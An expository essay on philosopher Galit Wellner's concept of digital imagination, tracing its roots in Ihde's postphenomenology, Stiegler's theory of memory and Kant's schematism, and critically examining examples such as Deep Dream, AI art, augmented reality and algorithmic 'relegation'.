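# Galit Wellner on digital imagination and the part AI plays in it

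## What is digital imagination, and which ideas does it start from?

The philosopher of technology Galit Wellner developed the concept of digital imagination to address whether software that produces surprising pictures and music is itself imagining, and what such software does to human imagination. Cases such as a portrait generated by a neural network and Shimon, a robot that improvises jazz, prompted these questions. *Digital Imagination* (Wellner, 2021) draws on two other philosophers of technology, the American Don Ihde and the Frenchman Bernard Stiegler, to address both.

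Wellner argues that people and digital technologies now imagine together. Digital imagination works by selecting, combining and linking layers of information. Software fills the layers and produces a great many variations, and people make sense of the result. The older "modern" imagination aimed instead at a new point of view, a new position from which to see or picture a thing. Wellner's account depends mainly on the premise that imagination changes with the tools people use, rather than being a fixed human endowment that a machine either has or lacks. AI therefore gives philosophers a reason to reconsider what the word "imagination" covers.

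Wellner is a senior lecturer at the Holon Institute of Technology in Israel and worked in law and high-tech marketing before turning to philosophy, according to Wellner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). Ihde co-supervised Wellner's doctorate, which Bar-Ilan University awarded in 2014. Much of Wellner's vocabulary comes from Ihde's school, postphenomenology.

### Postphenomenology and its four relations

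Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as people live through it. Classical phenomenology has two terms, an experiencing "I" and a world. Ihde added technology between them, making the relation I–technology–world. He claimed that technologies mediate the world for people and thereby transform their experience of it. Postphenomenologists therefore study particular technologies in use, such as a cell phone or a compass, and say little about technology as a single force.

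Ihde wrote the possible arrangements as short formulas, and Wellner (2024) goes through them one by one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits*. The arrow stands for intentionality, the directedness of experience towards something, and in Ihde's formulas it always points outwards from the I. Brackets either join two terms that operate as a single unit or mark a term that is no longer noticed.

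In embodiment relations the person and the technology act on the world as one:

(I–technology) → world

The example comes from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A woman in a feathered hat moves as if she were taller, because her sense of her own body has come to include the feather.

In hermeneutic relations (the word refers to interpretation) the technology and the world form the unit, and the person reads the world through the device:

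I → (technology–world)

Someone who watches the news takes in the event and the broadcast together.

Alterity relations are dealings with a technology as a "quasi-other", while the rest of the world recedes:

I → technology (–world)

A customer at a cash machine carries on a kind of dialogue with it, knowing perfectly well that nobody is behind the screen.

In background relations it is the technology that recedes:

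I → (technology–) world

Household electricity is the plain case. People notice it when it fails.

The formulas classify relations and not devices. A cell phone is a quasi-other when its owner interacts with it as with a partner, and part of a hermeneutic unit when the owner follows the news on it. Nor did the list stay at four. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek added relations for technologies that become part of the body, such as pacemakers. Wellner's own addition turns the arrow round:

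I ← technology–world

In the relation Wellner calls "relegation", the technology directs the person's experience and human intention drops to a lower rank. Wellner's example is fake news that bots repeat in different forms, which pushes a view of the world on people who did not seek it out.

Ihde's four formulas describe how people perceive, read or handle something that is present, and none was made to describe imagining. Ihde did write about imagination, but Wellner notes that he seldom connected it closely with technology. Wellner's concept of digital imagination is partly an attempt to make that connection.

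The formulas also show a relation at one moment, whereas Wellner's thesis concerns change over time. To explain that change, Wellner relies on co-shaping, the process in which people and technologies continually change each other. New technologies open up new ways of imagining, people who imagine in these ways develop further technologies, and the loop has no natural end. Wellner also uses co-shaping to reply to the worry that an algorithm cannot imagine because it has no body. On this view, the robot Shimon would play differently in a laboratory and in a club with a live audience, and the people present contribute the bodily element that it lacks. This reply works only if imagining is a joint process to begin with, so it doesn't help much with the question of whether the robot imagines on its own.

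Wellner's parallel case, attention, makes it easier to see how such a loop might run over a century or more. Drawing on the art historian Jonathan Crary, Wellner starts in the late nineteenth century, when factory work required people to watch monotonous machines for long hours and inattention became a problem called distraction. Cinema audiences then sat in the dark facing a single bright screen. With radio and television, people learned to switch between stations, and with the cell phone, it became ordinary to attend to several things at once. Wellner argues that when engineers built "attention" into neural networks, they copied the old idea of a searchlight trained on one object. This last step is weaker than the rest, because transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute many patterns of attention in parallel. But that doesn't undermine the general point that a capacity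 that looks timeless can have a history, and that machines can play a part in it.

### Kant's imagination, and where Wellner leaves it

Wellner sets out to revise Immanuel Kant's account of imagination. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant described two kinds of imagination. Reproductive imagination recalls what a person has perceived, such as the face of an absent friend. Productive imagination, which is more basic, joins sensations into a meaningful whole, so that a person perceives brown fur, a wet nose and a bark as one dog. Without it people could not experience objects at all, so they use it in ordinary seeing as much as in invention.

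Kant then had to explain how a general concept can fit the particular things that people see. He proposed that imagination uses a schema, which is a rule for producing an image that fits the concept. A mental picture is not enough, because any triangle that someone draws or pictures is right-angled, obtuse or acute, while the concept covers all three. The schema for "dog" lets a person sketch a four-footed animal of the right general kind without being limited to any particular dog. People cannot inspect a schema directly and see only the images it produces.

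Kant describes the "free play" of imagination and understanding in a later book, the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Understanding is his name for the faculty of concepts, and in everyday knowledge imagination serves it by supplying whatever fits the concept being used. When we find something beautiful, no concept determines our judgement. Imagination and understanding stimulate each other instead, and the pleasure of beauty comes from this interaction.

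An image generator learns from a very large number of examples how to produce one particular dog after another, without storing a picture of a dog in general. This procedure is at least reminiscent of a schema. Wellner goes further, arguing that AI systems use "schematization" over vast amounts of data to encode reproductive imagination, productive imagination and even fantasy, which Kant had left out of his account. Wellner also says that algorithms "automate" the free play by producing endless possibilities.

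Wellner argues that because algorithms now appear to fit Kant's description of human imagination, the description no longer captures what human imagining is, and philosophers should revise it to include how people and their technologies shape each other. Much of this argument depends on whether algorithms really fit the description, and Wellner writes cautiously that they "apparently" follow Kant's explanations. The likeness is closest for concepts such as "dog", which people also learn from examples. It is much looser for free play, which for Kant ends in a pleasure that somebody feels, because generating many variants does not by itself involve such a pleasure.

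Other philosophers of digital media have also drawn on Kant. In *Imaginative Machines or the Uselessness of Narrative*, Romele argued that digital technologies concern productive imagination, not memory, as several scholars had supposed. Wellner does not accept this choice between the two and makes memory one of the ingredients of imagination. This follows Stiegler, for whom technology is closely tied to memory kept outside the mind.

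Wellner's main disagreement with Kant is about whether imagination changes through history. Kant treats the workings of imagination as a condition of having any experience, the same for everyone at all times, while Wellner holds that they change as technologies change. In Wellner's formulation, a change in the technologies that mediate imagination necessarily alters its definition and meaning as well as its operation. This is stronger than the claim that new tools give people new things to imagine and new aids for imagining them, which hardly anyone would dispute. A Kantian could accept that weaker claim and reject Wellner's, on the ground that a new way of making pictures doesn't change how imagination joins sensations into objects.

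Wellner's example for the strong version is money. Wellner assigns coins, which can be seen and touched, to reproductive imagination, and bank notes and plastic cards, which represent a value, to productive imagination. Cryptocurrency has no coins to touch and, on Wellner's account, doesn't represent value the way bank notes do, yet it is not a fantasy, because it exists in the digital sphere. Wellner concludes that further categories are needed. The example is weaker than the thesis it has to support. Bank balances were entries in ledgers long before computers, and Kant's productive imagination is already at work when someone sees a coin as a coin, so the kinds of money don't match his distinction. The example does show that money's meaning lies much more in the future (what it might buy, what it might do for one's standing) than in how it looks.

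### The Nijmegen workshop and the order of the texts

Wellner tried several names before settling on one. A talk on Ihde and Stiegler in January 2018 was about "post-imagination". In May of that year Wellner gave a lecture titled "algorithmic imagination", and used the title again in 2021 and 2022. Wellner's 2018 essay in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, "Posthuman imagination: From modernity to augmented reality", uses a third name, which refers to an imagination that follows the modern one and is no longer purely human. "Digital imagination" appears in Wellner's record as the title of a course in 2019, and then as the title of the article on Ihde and Stiegler.

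That article grew out of the talk Wellner gave at a workshop at Radboud University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, on 10 and 11 January 2018. Pieter Lemmens and Yoni Van Den Eede had organised the workshop to bring Ihde and Stiegler together. Both men had put technical objects at the centre of phenomenology, but Lemmens and Van Den Eede (2021) explain in *Rethinking Technology in the Anthropocene* that the two had never had a serious dialogue before. A dispute in the field also lay behind the workshop. Since the 1990s many philosophers of technology, Ihde prominent among them, had turned from sweeping theories to close studies of single technologies. By 2018 others thought that this "empirical turn" had gone too far, given the reach of AI and the state of the planet, and wanted to ask again about the general conditions that technology sets for human life. Stiegler's work gave them much to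 build on. Wellner stood somewhat apart from this dispute, taking one concrete topic and asking what each thinker could add to it.

The papers appeared in the journal *Foundations of Science* with open peer commentary. The editors sent each expanded paper to two referees, who wrote commentaries under their own names. The author answered both in a final reply, and the journal printed the whole exchange. Thirty-three people contributed. Stiegler died in August 2020 before finishing his reply, and the editors put an obituary in its place.

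Readers of Wellner's article can therefore see what its referees thought of it, which blind review rarely allows. One referee, Liberati (2021), in *Reflections on an Externalized Digital Imagination*, accepted the thesis for the sake of argument and asked what follows if imagination lies partly outside the person. The article went online on 2 January 2021, followed by Liberati's commentary in March and Wellner's reply in April. The article's print version is dated 2022. In the reply, *Digital Imagination, Fantasy, AI Art*, Wellner (2021) turned to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who had brought fantasy back into the discussion after Kant set it aside. Husserl treated imagination as an activity resembling perception, a "quasi perception", which loosened the tie between imagination and images.

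Two further texts followed in 2024. "Can Algorithms Imagine?" is a chapter in *The Philosophy of Imagination*, a collection that Wellner edited with Geoffrey Dierckxsens and Marco Arienti. The collection extends co-shaping to art, ethics and social life. Liberati and Romele also contributed chapters, so the discussion has stayed within a fairly small group of scholars. The other text, the open-access chapter on human traits, discusses imagination alongside attention and states the theory most compactly.

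The theory's timing affects what it can be expected to explain. The article on Ihde and Stiegler came out three days before OpenAI announced DALL-E, which made it widely known that software could produce pictures from a written description. By 2024 Wellner could mention DALL-E as a common example, but still chose Google's older Deep Dream Generator, which alters an uploaded photograph round by round, because how it works is easier to follow.

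## How does Wellner combine Ihde and Stiegler into a theory of imagination in layers?

Ihde ties imagination to perception, and Stiegler ties it to memory. Wellner combines their views in a layered model, proposing that imagination consists of both perception and memory. Neither man set out a theory of layers. Wellner arrives at one partly by reading Ihde's scattered remarks on imagination, written over some forty years, as signs that imagination itself has changed.

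### Ihde on imagination, from the Necker cube to the compass

Ihde first wrote about imagination in *Sense and Significance* (1973), before technology became his main subject. He called imagining an "active synthesis" that goes beyond perception, and he found it hard to study because it concerns how people are present to themselves. According to Wellner, he dealt with this difficulty by following Merleau-Ponty and putting bodily perception first, then treating imagination mainly as something that perceivers do.

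Ihde showed how in *Experimental Phenomenology* (1986), using the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube whose front and back seem to swap places. With the cube and its variants, he got his readers to see a stage, a hallway, a gem, an insect and a headless robot. Some appear when the viewer treats the drawing as a view from above, others when the viewer treats it as a view from the front or as a flat pattern. The lines stay the same, and the viewer changes what appears by trying out positions.

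From this Ihde developed the idea of "multistability", that a phenomenon, and especially a technology, can have more than one stable meaning. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it unclear whether Ihde's technological cases, such as archery, vary in anything like the way the cube does. Wellner is interested instead in the fact that people looking for new points of view arrive at things that exist nowhere in the world, such as the headless robot. The reviewer's doubt doesn't affect that observation, but it does apply to the next step, where Wellner, like Ihde, moves from ways of seeing a picture to technologies in general.

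In *Bodies in Technology* (2002), Ihde asked what it is like to imagine flying. A person can imagine it from inside the flying body or watch that body from outside. Ihde gave some priority to the first, the "here-body", and connected the second with virtual reality. Wellner sees perception starting to lose its primacy around this time, though even the disembodied onlooker still has a point of view.

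The most important text for the layered model is Ihde's (2008) article on design software, *From da Vinci to CAD and beyond*. In it, Ihde described planning his new kitchen in 1992 with a computer-assisted design (CAD) program at a supplier's. He entered the dimensions, picked cabinets and appliances from a menu, moved them about and looked at the virtual room from different sides. In the article on Ihde and Stiegler, Wellner treats CAD as a case of layers, a term Ihde does not use for this, because such programs let the user show or hide water pipes, electricity or furniture as well as change perspective.

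Ihde's own point was nearly the opposite. The program allowed only a standard three-dimensional projection and stock parts, so he thought an amateur was "quite unlikely to produce any imaginative design". In his view, most CAD merely made an old way of seeing faster and easier. He traced this way of seeing to the perspective in Leonardo da Vinci's drawings and found it again in software for designing Danish windmills. By Wellner's own criterion, the kitchen of 1992 therefore belongs to modern imagination, because the user could vary the viewpoint and the position of the cupboards.

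Wellner also applies Ihde's phrase "radically new visualizations" to CAD, but Ihde used it for computer processing combined with imaging instruments. For example, a space probe sends data that its operators turn back into pictures, and astronomers make images from radio waves and X-rays that no eye can see. These pages would have served Wellner better than the kitchen example, because in them Ihde mentions tomography, which can combine images into composites or isolate single slices. This is quite close to layers that people can separate and recombine.

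In 2015 Ihde distinguished two ways instruments extend perception. In the first, people perceive what they otherwise could not, as when radio astronomers "see" the radiation of remote stars. In the second, an instrument translates what people cannot sense into something they can read, as a compass does with the Earth's magnetic field, which some animals sense directly. Wellner counts both as layers over reality, because neither depends on finding another point of view. Wellner acknowledges that Ihde did not refer explicitly to imagination here, so the link is an inference. It is debatable, because an astronomer reading a radio map wants to know what is there, while someone who imagines need not be right about anything.

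### From points of view to layers

In a 2018 essay, Wellner presents this development as historical. The modern search for new points of view developed alongside optical technologies, from the telescope to photography and cinema, which gave people views they could not otherwise have had. Digital imagination develops with augmented reality and similar tools, and it can reorder layers as well as select and combine them.

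Augmented reality places computer-generated material over a live view of the surroundings. With Layar, an early augmented reality app, a visitor to the Brandenburg Gate could hold up a phone and see the Berlin Wall standing there again. Without moving, the visitor could then switch to another layer and see information about nearby cafés over the same view.

The word "layers" fits such tools well, since developers design augmented reality and 3D printing in layers. The claim that people who use these tools come to imagine in layers is harder to support, and Wellner relies on co-shaping to make it. The hypothesis is plausible, but in the 2024 chapter Wellner argues for it from descriptions of devices and other philosophers' work, and doesn't compare how people imagined before and after such tools spread.

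The two periods also overlap more than the claim suggests. Ihde pointed out that Leonardo drew the inside of the body as if the skin were nearly transparent, and drew machines in the style of exploded diagrams. Architects layered sheets of tracing paper long before they had computers. And augmented reality still depends on a point of view, because the phone must detect where it is pointing before it can put the Wall in the right place. In *Augmented Imagination*, Dalmasso and Pirandello (2024) use the same technology to argue that imagination is a material process that happens when people handle and explore the world. They give the body a larger role than Wellner does, although she says only that embodiment loses its primacy. The historical claim is best read as one about emphasis, since a technique that draughtsmen once used is now available to anyone with a phone.

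### Stiegler on memory, schema and image

Someone has to record and store a layer before anyone can switch it on. Stiegler writes about such stored memory, starting from Husserl's analysis of melody. A listener hears a note as part of a tune only because they still hold the preceding notes in the present, which Stiegler calls primary retention. Recalling the tune the next day is secondary retention. Husserl kept the two apart, assigning primary retention to perception and secondary retention to imagination.

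In *L'imagination transcendantale en mille points*, a lecture first given in 2002, Stiegler (2020) objected that secondary retention shapes primary retention. Someone who plays the same recording twice hears it differently the second time because the memory of the first hearing affects what they pick out. If so, there is some imagination in all perception. In *Blockbusters and the Art House Cinema of Consciousness*, Lindberg (2024) explains Stiegler's view through film-making, with perception providing the material that imagination edits.

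Before the phonograph, nobody could make this comparison, because no two live performances are the same. The record is what Stiegler calls a tertiary retention, a memory stored outside the mind. He also counts writing, photographs, films, monuments and objects in general as tertiary retentions, because they give people a past they did not live through.

Stiegler's phonograph argument shows only that recordings let listeners notice how memory guides hearing, and memory presumably guided hearing in concert halls too. To show that technology shapes perception, he also needs the premise that much of what people remember comes from records, books and films. That is easy to accept in the case of someone who knows a symphony from a single recording.

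Stiegler then matched the three retentions with the three syntheses, or acts of joining, that Kant said make experience possible in the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Apprehension (primary retention) takes in impressions one after another, reproduction (secondary) brings back earlier ones, and recognition (tertiary) unites them under a concept, as one object for one consciousness. He argued that Kant confused the first two. When someone draws a line in thought, they must keep the earlier parts in mind while they add the later ones. This is primary retention, but Kant called it reproduction.

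The third match is the surprising one, since Kant doesn't mention external memory when he discusses recognition. Stiegler calls the sheet of paper a crutch for the understanding, and his evidence is Kant's own book. Kant rewrote parts of it between 1781 and 1787 and insisted that the substance had not changed. He could examine and unify his thinking over those years because he had put it into sentences that he could reread, compare and rearrange.

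A Kantian can reply that Kant meant recognition to explain how anyone sees a line or a dog, which doesn't require a manuscript. Kant must also have already had a unified consciousness to reread the sentences as his own. Stiegler's example works much better for long, reflective thought than for ordinary perception.

In *Technics and Time, 3*, Stiegler extended the argument to schemas. Kant had separated the schema, a rule for producing images, from every particular image. Stiegler replied that a schema never appears without an image, and that "there can be no mental image without an objective image" (quoted in Oraldi, *Phantasy, Technology, Critique*, 2024). On this view, a child's rule for picturing a dog is shaped partly by picture books and films. Taken strictly, the claim seems too strong, because a child who has met dogs but never seen a picture of one can presumably still picture a dog.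 Wellner needs only the weaker claim that the images people make and store affect how they imagine.

Beaubois (2025), in *Schematism and Technology from Kant to Simondon*, gives some support to the weaker claim. Beaubois notes that the watchmaker in one of Kant's examples follows a rule-governed procedure, as a schema requires. But the rules come partly from the materials, whose shapes and interactions determine whether the clock will work. A schema can therefore depend on things outside the mind even when nobody is looking at a picture.

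Stiegler's theory also had a political purpose. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two critics of mass culture, had accused the film industry of doing its customers' schematizing for them. In *Transcendental imagination in a thousand points*, the English version of the lecture, Stiegler (2018) explained that an industry could do this because schemas had always depended on external memory and so had been open to industrial production from the start. For Stiegler, then, imagination was never purely inner. People have to imagine a device before they can build it, and what they imagine draws on what earlier people recorded, so Stiegler's account of memory also describes Wellner's co-shaping.

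### Perception and memory in one model

Wellner combines Ihde's account of how a device changes what someone perceives now with Stiegler's account of how stored memories affect what that person notices. For example, a person looking at a kitchen wall sees plaster, but a device can change that perception, as Ihde describes, by adding a layer that shows the course of the pipes, which the eye cannot see. In Stiegler's account, this layer is also a memory outside the mind, because somebody recorded the information earlier and it remains available after that person has forgotten it. Once there are several layers, people can link them in new ways. Wellner's own addition is to locate digital imagination in this linking.

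As an illustration, which is not Wellner's, take a kitchen plan with five layers: walls, pipes, wiring, furniture and lights. Each can be on or off, so the number of possible views, including the blank one, is:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

All 32 show the kitchen from the same viewpoint, so a search for new points of view would find none of the 32. A sixth layer would double the number to 64. If the upper layers hide the lower ones, their order matters too, and five layers allow 326 arrangements.

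Suppose the view with only pipes and wiring shows a socket right behind the tap. The owner needs to see this combination, but nothing in the 32 views marks it as more important than furniture with lights. The owner picks it out because they know that water near a socket is dangerous. A program could warn them if somebody had supplied a rule about sockets and taps, but none of the five layers contains that rule. This is why Wellner's model leaves the meaning of the links to people.

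Imagination takes more than perception and memory. Recognising a friend across the street takes both, but we wouldn't call it imagining. As Oraldi explains, Husserl held that memory presents something absent as having really existed, while imagination presents it as merely possible. In Wellner's theory, perception and memory don't account for this difference, so it has to come from people rearranging the layers to see how things might be.

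Wellner also applies the model to the person. Wellner describes imagination as "plateaus", a word borrowed from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. The technology governs some plateaus and the experiencing "I" governs others. This is partly a way to resist relegation, the relation in which the technology directs the person's experience. People can redirect the technology's part in imagining by recombining the plateaus or adding new ones. But Wellner gives no test for telling which plateaus the technology governs, which people would need to know in order to resist.

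### Does cryptocurrency escape Kant's categories?

Cryptocurrency is Wellner's main evidence that imagination needs categories beyond Kant's. It has no coins to touch, and it is worth the same whether its owner reads the balance on a computer or a phone, so the bodily side of reading the balance explains very little about what cryptocurrency is.

These are good reasons to think that perception matters little to money, but Kant's theory can still apply to money. In his chapter on schemas, Kant considers numbers too large to picture. Five dots on a page are an image of five, but nobody can take in a thousand dots at a glance, so people think of a thousand through a method for producing that many. People can think of a balance of a thousand coins in the same way, whether the coins are gold or digital.

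Kant also allowed for things that have no direct image. Beaubois describes his distinction between schematism and "symbolization", in which people represent something only through its consequences, by analogy. They may think of God as related to living things as a watchmaker is to a clock. The value of money also appears in its consequences, in what someone will give for it. The comparison is imperfect, because Kant reserved symbolization for ideas that no experience could match, and buying something is an ordinary experience. So cryptocurrency doesn't fit Wellner's pairing of kinds of money with kinds of imagination, but it still fits Kant's own categories, as a concept that schemas can handle.

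The example better supports what Wellner takes from Stiegler. A bitcoin exists only in a shared record of transactions kept on many computers, which makes it an almost pure case of tertiary retention. The example also reveals a gap in the model. When people imagine things about money, they mostly think about the future, whereas perception deals with the present and memory with the past. Stiegler had the means to fill this gap, because Husserl had paired retention with "protention", the expectation of what comes next. Oraldi notes that the philosopher Yuk Hui has since proposed "tertiary protention", in which digital algorithms take on part of this anticipation. Wellner's synthesis has no comparable third element alongside perception and memory.

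## What part of imagining does AI take over, and what is left to people?

Wellner gives two answers. In the article on Ihde and Stiegler, AI takes part in imagining and people decide what the results mean. In the writings on relegation, which begin with a 2020 chapter on augmented reality, AI takes over and sets the direction, while human intention becomes secondary. Wellner could therefore seem like an optimist or a pessimist to someone who read only one group of texts.

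### A portrait, a sketch and a marimba

Wellner's first answer is that AI fills the layers with data, so that people can examine more options and concentrate on the best ones. AI also suggests links between layers, but these links are statistical and depend on the training data. People give the links meaning, or find it there, and set up new layers.

Some of Wellner's three examples fit this division better than others. A generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, produced the portrait. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator estimates whether a given picture comes from the generator or from a collection of real ones. Training makes the discriminator better at detecting generated pictures and the generator better at producing ones that escape detection. After training, the generator can produce any number of pictures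 that could pass for members of the collection. People choose the collection beforehand and pick a picture afterwards, but they have no part in how the network learns from the collection and generates pictures.

The drawing program, in which a person starts a sketch and a neural network completes it, fits much better. Programs of this kind typically treat a drawing as a sequence of pen strokes and predict the next strokes from other people's drawings. The person looks at what the program adds and keeps it or draws over it. The links here are statistical, in that two pointed ears will probably lead to a cat. A person who wants something unusual, such as a cat with a propeller, has to draw the unusual part.

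Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba with four arms, is the hardest case for the idea that software supplies variations and people sort through them. During a concert, the robot plays a phrase, and the other musicians must take it up or let it go while the music continues. Nobody looks through a set of options and keeps the best. Co-shaping describes this well, since each player's next phrase depends on what the others have just done.

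Lindberg defends a more cautious version of the first answer. Lindberg thinks generative AI does not itself imagine, but imagination can occur in well-constituted assemblies of people and AI systems. This view is compatible with all three examples and doesn't require showing that a generator carries out Kant's free play. Lindberg also distinguishes more imaginative uses of AI in art from less imaginative ones, which is useful because a person can always accept the first picture that appears.

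### Relegation and the reversed arrow

The word "relegation" plays on "delegation", the French sociologist Bruno Latour's term for handing a human task to a device. A speed bump, for instance, does some of the work of a traffic officer. In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Wellner (2024) calls relegation a kind of delegation "imposed on the end user", who never agreed to hand anything over.

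The reversed arrow expresses this:

I ← technology–world

Wellner uses the term "technological intentionality" for the way a system steers what a person perceives and does. Wellner adds that people shape and direct this intentionality, so the term doesn't imply that software has wishes of its own.

In the guide, Wellner reverses the arrow in all four of Ihde's relations. She also replaces "technology" with "algorithm", and "world" with "dataset" because an AI system has only its data to represent the world.

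| Ihde's relation | Wellner's version for AI | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Algorithmic bodily relations | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | A camera at a border gate identifies a traveller's face |
| Hermeneutic | Maximum opacity | I ← (algorithm–dataset) | A platform selects and orders a user's news |
| Alterity | "Her" | I ← algorithm (–dataset) | An autocomplete function proposes the next word |
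| Background | Background collection | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | A program analyses people's browsing histories |

The news feed and the autocomplete function bear most directly on imagination, because both affect what comes to mind. Wellner's main example of relegation in imagining, however, is Deep Dream. The Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev released it in 2015 as a way of looking inside networks that recognise images. It starts from a network that can already tell many kinds of object apart, and then works in rounds:

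1. The program feeds a photograph into the network and measures how strongly a chosen part of the network responds.
2. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would strengthen that response.
3. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction.
4. It feeds the altered picture back in and starts again.

In symbols, if x is the picture, R(x) the strength of the response and η a small step size, each round computes

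new x = x + η · ∂R/∂x

Deep Dream keeps the network fixed and adjusts the picture, the reverse of what developers do when they train a network. memo.tv's *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015) compares the process to seeing a rabbit in a cloud, drawing it and then looking at the drawing. Faint resemblances grow into snouts, eyes and fur. Dogs appeared all over the early pictures because the training images included many breeds.

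Wellner counts each round of Deep Dream as a layer and holds that digital imagination operates more as the layers accumulate. The changes don't follow the intention of the person who uploaded the photograph, which is why Wellner reverses the arrow. Wellner is right about the direction of the changes, since the dogs come from the training data and not from the user. But the user chose the photograph and can stop after any round. A designer can also switch off the layers of a kitchen plan one at a time, whereas round five of Deep Dream works on the output of round four, so nobody can remove round four and keep round five. Deep Dream is therefore a better example of losing control over a picture than of imagining in layers.

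Wellner's other example is false news that bots repeat in different forms. Someone may see the same invented story as a post, a picture and a comment, and take these for three separate sources. Wellner argues that the repetition imposes a way of imagining the world as well as a view of it. The example also counts against measuring imagination by the number of variations, since a hundred versions of one story give a reader hardly anything to choose between. The idea of automated free play encourages that measure.

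The harshest account of relegation is in "Futures of Reality", an essay by Wellner that Schulz, Schröter and Ernst (2023) published in *Tech | Imaginations*, a journal issue on technology and imagination. Wellner begins with a navigation app, which places traffic, speed traps and a suggested route over a map. The driver and the app both do some of the directing, so the formula has two arrows pointing outwards:

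I → (technology → world)

The driver has to exercise free will from moment to moment, for example when the app recommends a detour around a jam that the driver cannot see. Wellner argues that once AI personalises such layers, the first arrow turns round:

I ← (technology → world)

Wellner describes this as "forcing the user to obey", and cites workers in robotic warehouses and on gig platforms who must follow an algorithm even on when to eat or go to the toilet. She contrasts them with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that would give people any experiences they liked. Nozick asked whether anyone should enter the machine. Wellner wants to extend the question of free will to all the time people spend using such technologies.

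The warehouse is a poor model for the other cases because workers there obey instructions from an employer who can dismiss them. A shopper who received the same instructions on a phone could ignore them. "Forcing" is an accurate word for what happens in some workplaces, but it exaggerates the effect of a personalised map on a driver.

### Plateaus, and whether the two answers agree

To remedy relegation, Wellner proposes thinking of imagination, and of the self that imagines, as made of plateaus. In Deleuze and Guattari's work, a plateau is a region that can connect with others at any point, with no summit or centre that governs the whole. For Wellner, plateaus are parts of a person's subjectivity that intersect and shape each other. Since no single part controls the self, an algorithm that governs one plateau doesn't control the whole person.

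The navigation app may illustrate Wellner's advice to recombine plateaus and add new ones, though Wellner doesn't use it for this purpose. The app determines the route, but the driver also has a plan for the day and remembers a road along the coast, neither of which is in the app. If the driver adds the coast road as a stop, the app calculates a new route, so the driver has redirected it without switching it off.

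The remedy depends on noticing what the system is doing. In one of the guide's examples, WhatsApp's Hebrew autocomplete often proposes the male form of a word to a woman who has typed the female one. She can insist on the female form, though doing so is tiresome. In another example, researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting. The platform delivered those for lumber jobs to an audience over 90% male and those for janitors to one over 65% female. Women who never saw the lumber advertisements could not use the remedy, because they had nothing to reject or recombine.

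Wellner says in the same guide that the end user "cannot resist" relegation, so it makes no difference whether we call the user active or passive. This claim is too strong for the autocomplete example, and if it were generally true, the plateaus would not be a remedy. The two examples suggest that it is more useful to ask whether people can see and refuse what the system proposes. If they can, recombining may be enough. When the system selects out of sight, Wellner turns to regulators and asks for disclosure of things like biases in the datasets.

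The two answers conflict most sharply over meaning. In the model from the article on Ihde and Stiegler, only people produce meaning. In the 2024 chapter on human traits, Wellner writes that in the age of AI the "I" does not freely produce meaning and the technological system imposes it. Yet a few paragraphs later she again describes people as producing meaning from the results.

The two answers can be reconciled through the word "freely". Someone who reads a false story still has to interpret it, and no bot can do that for them. But the bots control the material, and a person who sees only one side of a question will probably interpret it in a predictable way. On this reading, people always produce the meaning, but how freely they do so depends on the system. "Meaning is left to people" then becomes less reassuring than it sounded in 2021, because it no longer implies that people are in charge.

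Wellner's guide partly supports this reading. In it, Wellner argues that human and technological intentionality need not oppose each other, and that regulation should secure cooperation and prevent AI from dominating. On this view, the aim is participation without relegation. The chapter on human traits complicates this, because Wellner describes layered imagination itself as a combination of hermeneutic relations and relegation. Digital imagination therefore seems to involve some loss of human direction even when it goes well.

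### Spiders, pig cells and creative algorithms

In the 2021 reply to the referees, Wellner used art to discuss the division of work between AI and people, because art is the activity people most often associate with imaginative creativity. Wellner defined art as arranging materials to produce meaning, and compared AI art with bioart, in which artists work with living things. The examples include an exhibition in which Tomás Saraceno shows webs spun by spiders, and *Pig Wings*, for which Oron Catts, Ionat Zurr and Guy Ben-Ary grew pig tissue in the shape of wings.

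Wellner argues that in both kinds of art, the non-human partner arranges the materials and people produce the meaning. The spider places threads that gallery visitors see as a sculpture, and an algorithm places pixels that somebody sees as a portrait. Wellner concludes that algorithms can count as creative by human standards, provided we accept a new mode of imagination that people and algorithms shape and share.

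The definition of art does not mention creativity, however, so it cannot support this conclusion alone. The argument also needs the premise that whatever arranges the materials of an artwork is creative, which would make the spider and the pig cells creative too. Wellner could accept this, or could say that the partners are creative only together. The second reply fits the idea of a shared imagination much better, but it gives up the claim that the algorithm is creative in its own right and leaves a position close to Lindberg's.

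Wellner concedes that the division of labour is "not clear-cut". In *Pig Wings*, people did much of the arranging, because the cells grew over a scaffold that the artists had already made in the form of wings. In AI art, the algorithm also contributes some of the meaning. An image generator learns from pictures that people made, chose and often captioned, so its arrangements carry traces of what those pictures meant to them. A spider does not learn from past sculpture, so the comparison with bioart understates the algorithm's contribution to meaning, even if that contribution comes only from people.

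### New layers and too many options

In the model, people also set up new layers and choose among the options. Deep Dream suggests why setting up new layers might need a person. According to memo.tv, its network had learned to recognise images from over 20,000 categories. The program can merge these categories, and it became known for "puppyslugs", which are part dog and part slug, but it cannot add new ones. Someone who liked the hybrids could make them a new category and collect pictures of them to train another network.

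Statistical links can have a similar limit. In the guide, Wellner gives the example of Gmail's Smart Compose. When users typed that they were meeting an investor the following week, it suggested asking whether they wanted to meet "him", never "her". Google explained that most investors are male. Wellner points out that such emails go back into the system and reinforce the suggestion, even if the number of female investors rises. Users noticed the missing option, and Google then stopped the function from making gendered suggestions instead of adding "her".

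Both programs date from the 2010s, and their limits don't mean that inventing new layers will always be human work. Wellner has little reason to assume it will. If people and technologies continually change each other, the division of work between them should change too, and the 2021 article describes that division at a particular moment.

Choosing raises a different problem, because the number of options grows so fast. Anyone could look through the 32 views of the five-layer kitchen plan in a few minutes, but a plan with twenty layers has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, views. Looking at each one for a second would take about twelve days without a break. Producing more options therefore doesn't by itself help anyone find the best one.

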